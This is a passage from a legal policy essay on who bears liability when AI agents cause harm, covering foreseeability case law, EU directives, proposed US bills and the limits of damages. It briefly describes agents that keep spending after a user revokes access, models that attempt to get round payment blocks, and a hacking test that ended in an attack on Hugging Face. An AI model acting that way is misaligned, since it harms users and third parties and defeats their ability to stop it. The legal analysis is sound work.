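The hardest negligence cases will concern harm that an agent caused in an unexpected way, such as by paying with a card number from an old email after its user had cut off its access to her payment account. The provider could argue that no engineer had seen or imagined this sequence of actions. Negligence law requires people to guard against dangers they can anticipate, and making a provider pay for every unexpected harm would impose liability without fault.

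English case law offers some support. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a bath of molten liquid and set off a chemical reaction that nobody knew was possible. The eruption burned a worker. The court rejected his claim, although it was foreseeable that a falling cover might splash someone.

The user could cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) in reply. Workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was severely burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. He won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Likewise, a provider need not predict the old email to foresee that an agent might keep spending after its user had tried to stop it.

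*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that agents are opaque and unpredictable because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over designs people could interpret, and that a developer should not benefit from unpredictability it helped to create. It proposes that courts adopt clear rules recognising a duty of care for personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, but still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and how far liability extends.

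The argument about choice is weaker if the developer had no comparably capable design that was easier to predict. The developer was then choosing whether to sell the agent at all, which is a larger question than whether to add a safeguard. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not apply to the hotel bill.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes it. Harm by an agent is always foreseeable if described only as "an agent did something harmful", but almost never if described as "this agent used a card number from a three-year-old email". The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law provides a sensible middle course, under which a court considers which risks made the defendant's conduct careless. Failing to provide a working stop control is careless because the agent may keep acting against its user's wishes, and spending from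 another card is an example of that. The unforeseeability defence should therefore usually fail against a claim about a missing or broken stop control. It is stronger for a model developer accused of failing to train out a behaviour that nobody had observed.

### Where model developers may escape

The traveller has no contract with the developer of the model behind the travel firm's agent, and the developer can use its own contract with the travel firm to pass the cost of claims on to the firm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues in a model bill for US states that developers of the most advanced models routinely do this, although they alone control the design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe.

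A model is also only one component of an agent. If it returned a sensible request to book a hotel and the travel firm had no way to block the payment, the fault lies with the travel firm. This result is usually right, but it is less satisfactory when the model itself generates attempts to get round a block, because the developer holds the evidence needed to prove a flaw in the model.

The EU's revised directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may limit this defence.

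A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove a causal link in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for new legislation with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Gaps remain "especially for AI model developers", according to Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

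One remedy would be to make developers liable for harm even when they have taken care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply the American rule for activities such as blasting with explosives, arguing that some of advanced AI's risk to digital infrastructure cannot be eliminated. That argument reasonably fits OpenAI's test of hacking agents that ended in an attack on Hugging Face, but it hardly fits an agent booking a hotel.

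### The SAFE AI Act and other American bills

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. Lawsuits cannot replace regulation if claimants have no valid claim, and several members of Congress have proposed giving them one.

The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The text followed on 2 December, but only as a discussion draft without legal force (Targeted News Service).

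According to Hashim and colleagues' summary, the act's liability clause would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer could no longer defend itself by saying it never meant the agent to attack anyone. Under the clause as described, Hugging Face could probably have claimed against OpenAI, but the traveller probably could not claim for her hotel bill because she is a user, not a third party. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

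Other proposals overlap with this one. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

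The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the claims the Act would allow against developers. A missing revocation function could count as defective design, and a failed stop button as a breach of warranty. Unlike EU law, the text published by the U.S. Congress defines a "deployer" to include someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, which would cover the traveller. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications. But Stone explains in *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* that they could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent.

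### Why damages may not produce a working stop function

In theory, a company that has to pay for all the harm its agents cause will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The Institute for Law & AI prefers this form of liability to checking compliance with a safety plan, because it wants developers to ask what would make their systems safe rather than how to meet formal requirements. The government would then not have to decide how a stop button should work. If developers also need insurance, insurers could test stop functions before agreeing to cover a developer.

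The theory depends on victims suing and winning. Few people will hire a lawyer over 370 euros. If 2,000 customers each lose that much and only 20 claim, the travel firm pays 7,400 euros for 740,000 euros of harm, and ignoring the problem is cheaper than fixing it. Group claims can narrow this gap, but American companies often require customers to waive such claims and use private arbitration instead. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would prohibit forced arbitration, allow class actions and void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability.

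Liability deters a firm too little when the possible losses exceed its assets. A travel firm with two million euros in assets would lose no more from a 50-million-euro judgment than from a two-million-euro one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger loss.

Liability can discourage providers from keeping control over their agents. Perplexity escaped Amazon's hacking claim, at least for a time, partly because its own servers did not contact Amazon's. Another provider might conclude that a court will blame it less if it has less control over a running agent. Liability may also discourage detailed logs, which help to stop and investigate an agent but also give claimants evidence.

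Damages also come too late to coordinate a stop, and paying them may not change how the companies involved operate. The travel firm might settle with the traveller a year later without changing its product, and that payment would not make the car service start checking its keys. Courts and the FTC can order a company to change its conduct, which could include building a stop function and testing it regularly. But such an order normally follows a proven or admitted failure, or a settlement, and binds only the companies it names.
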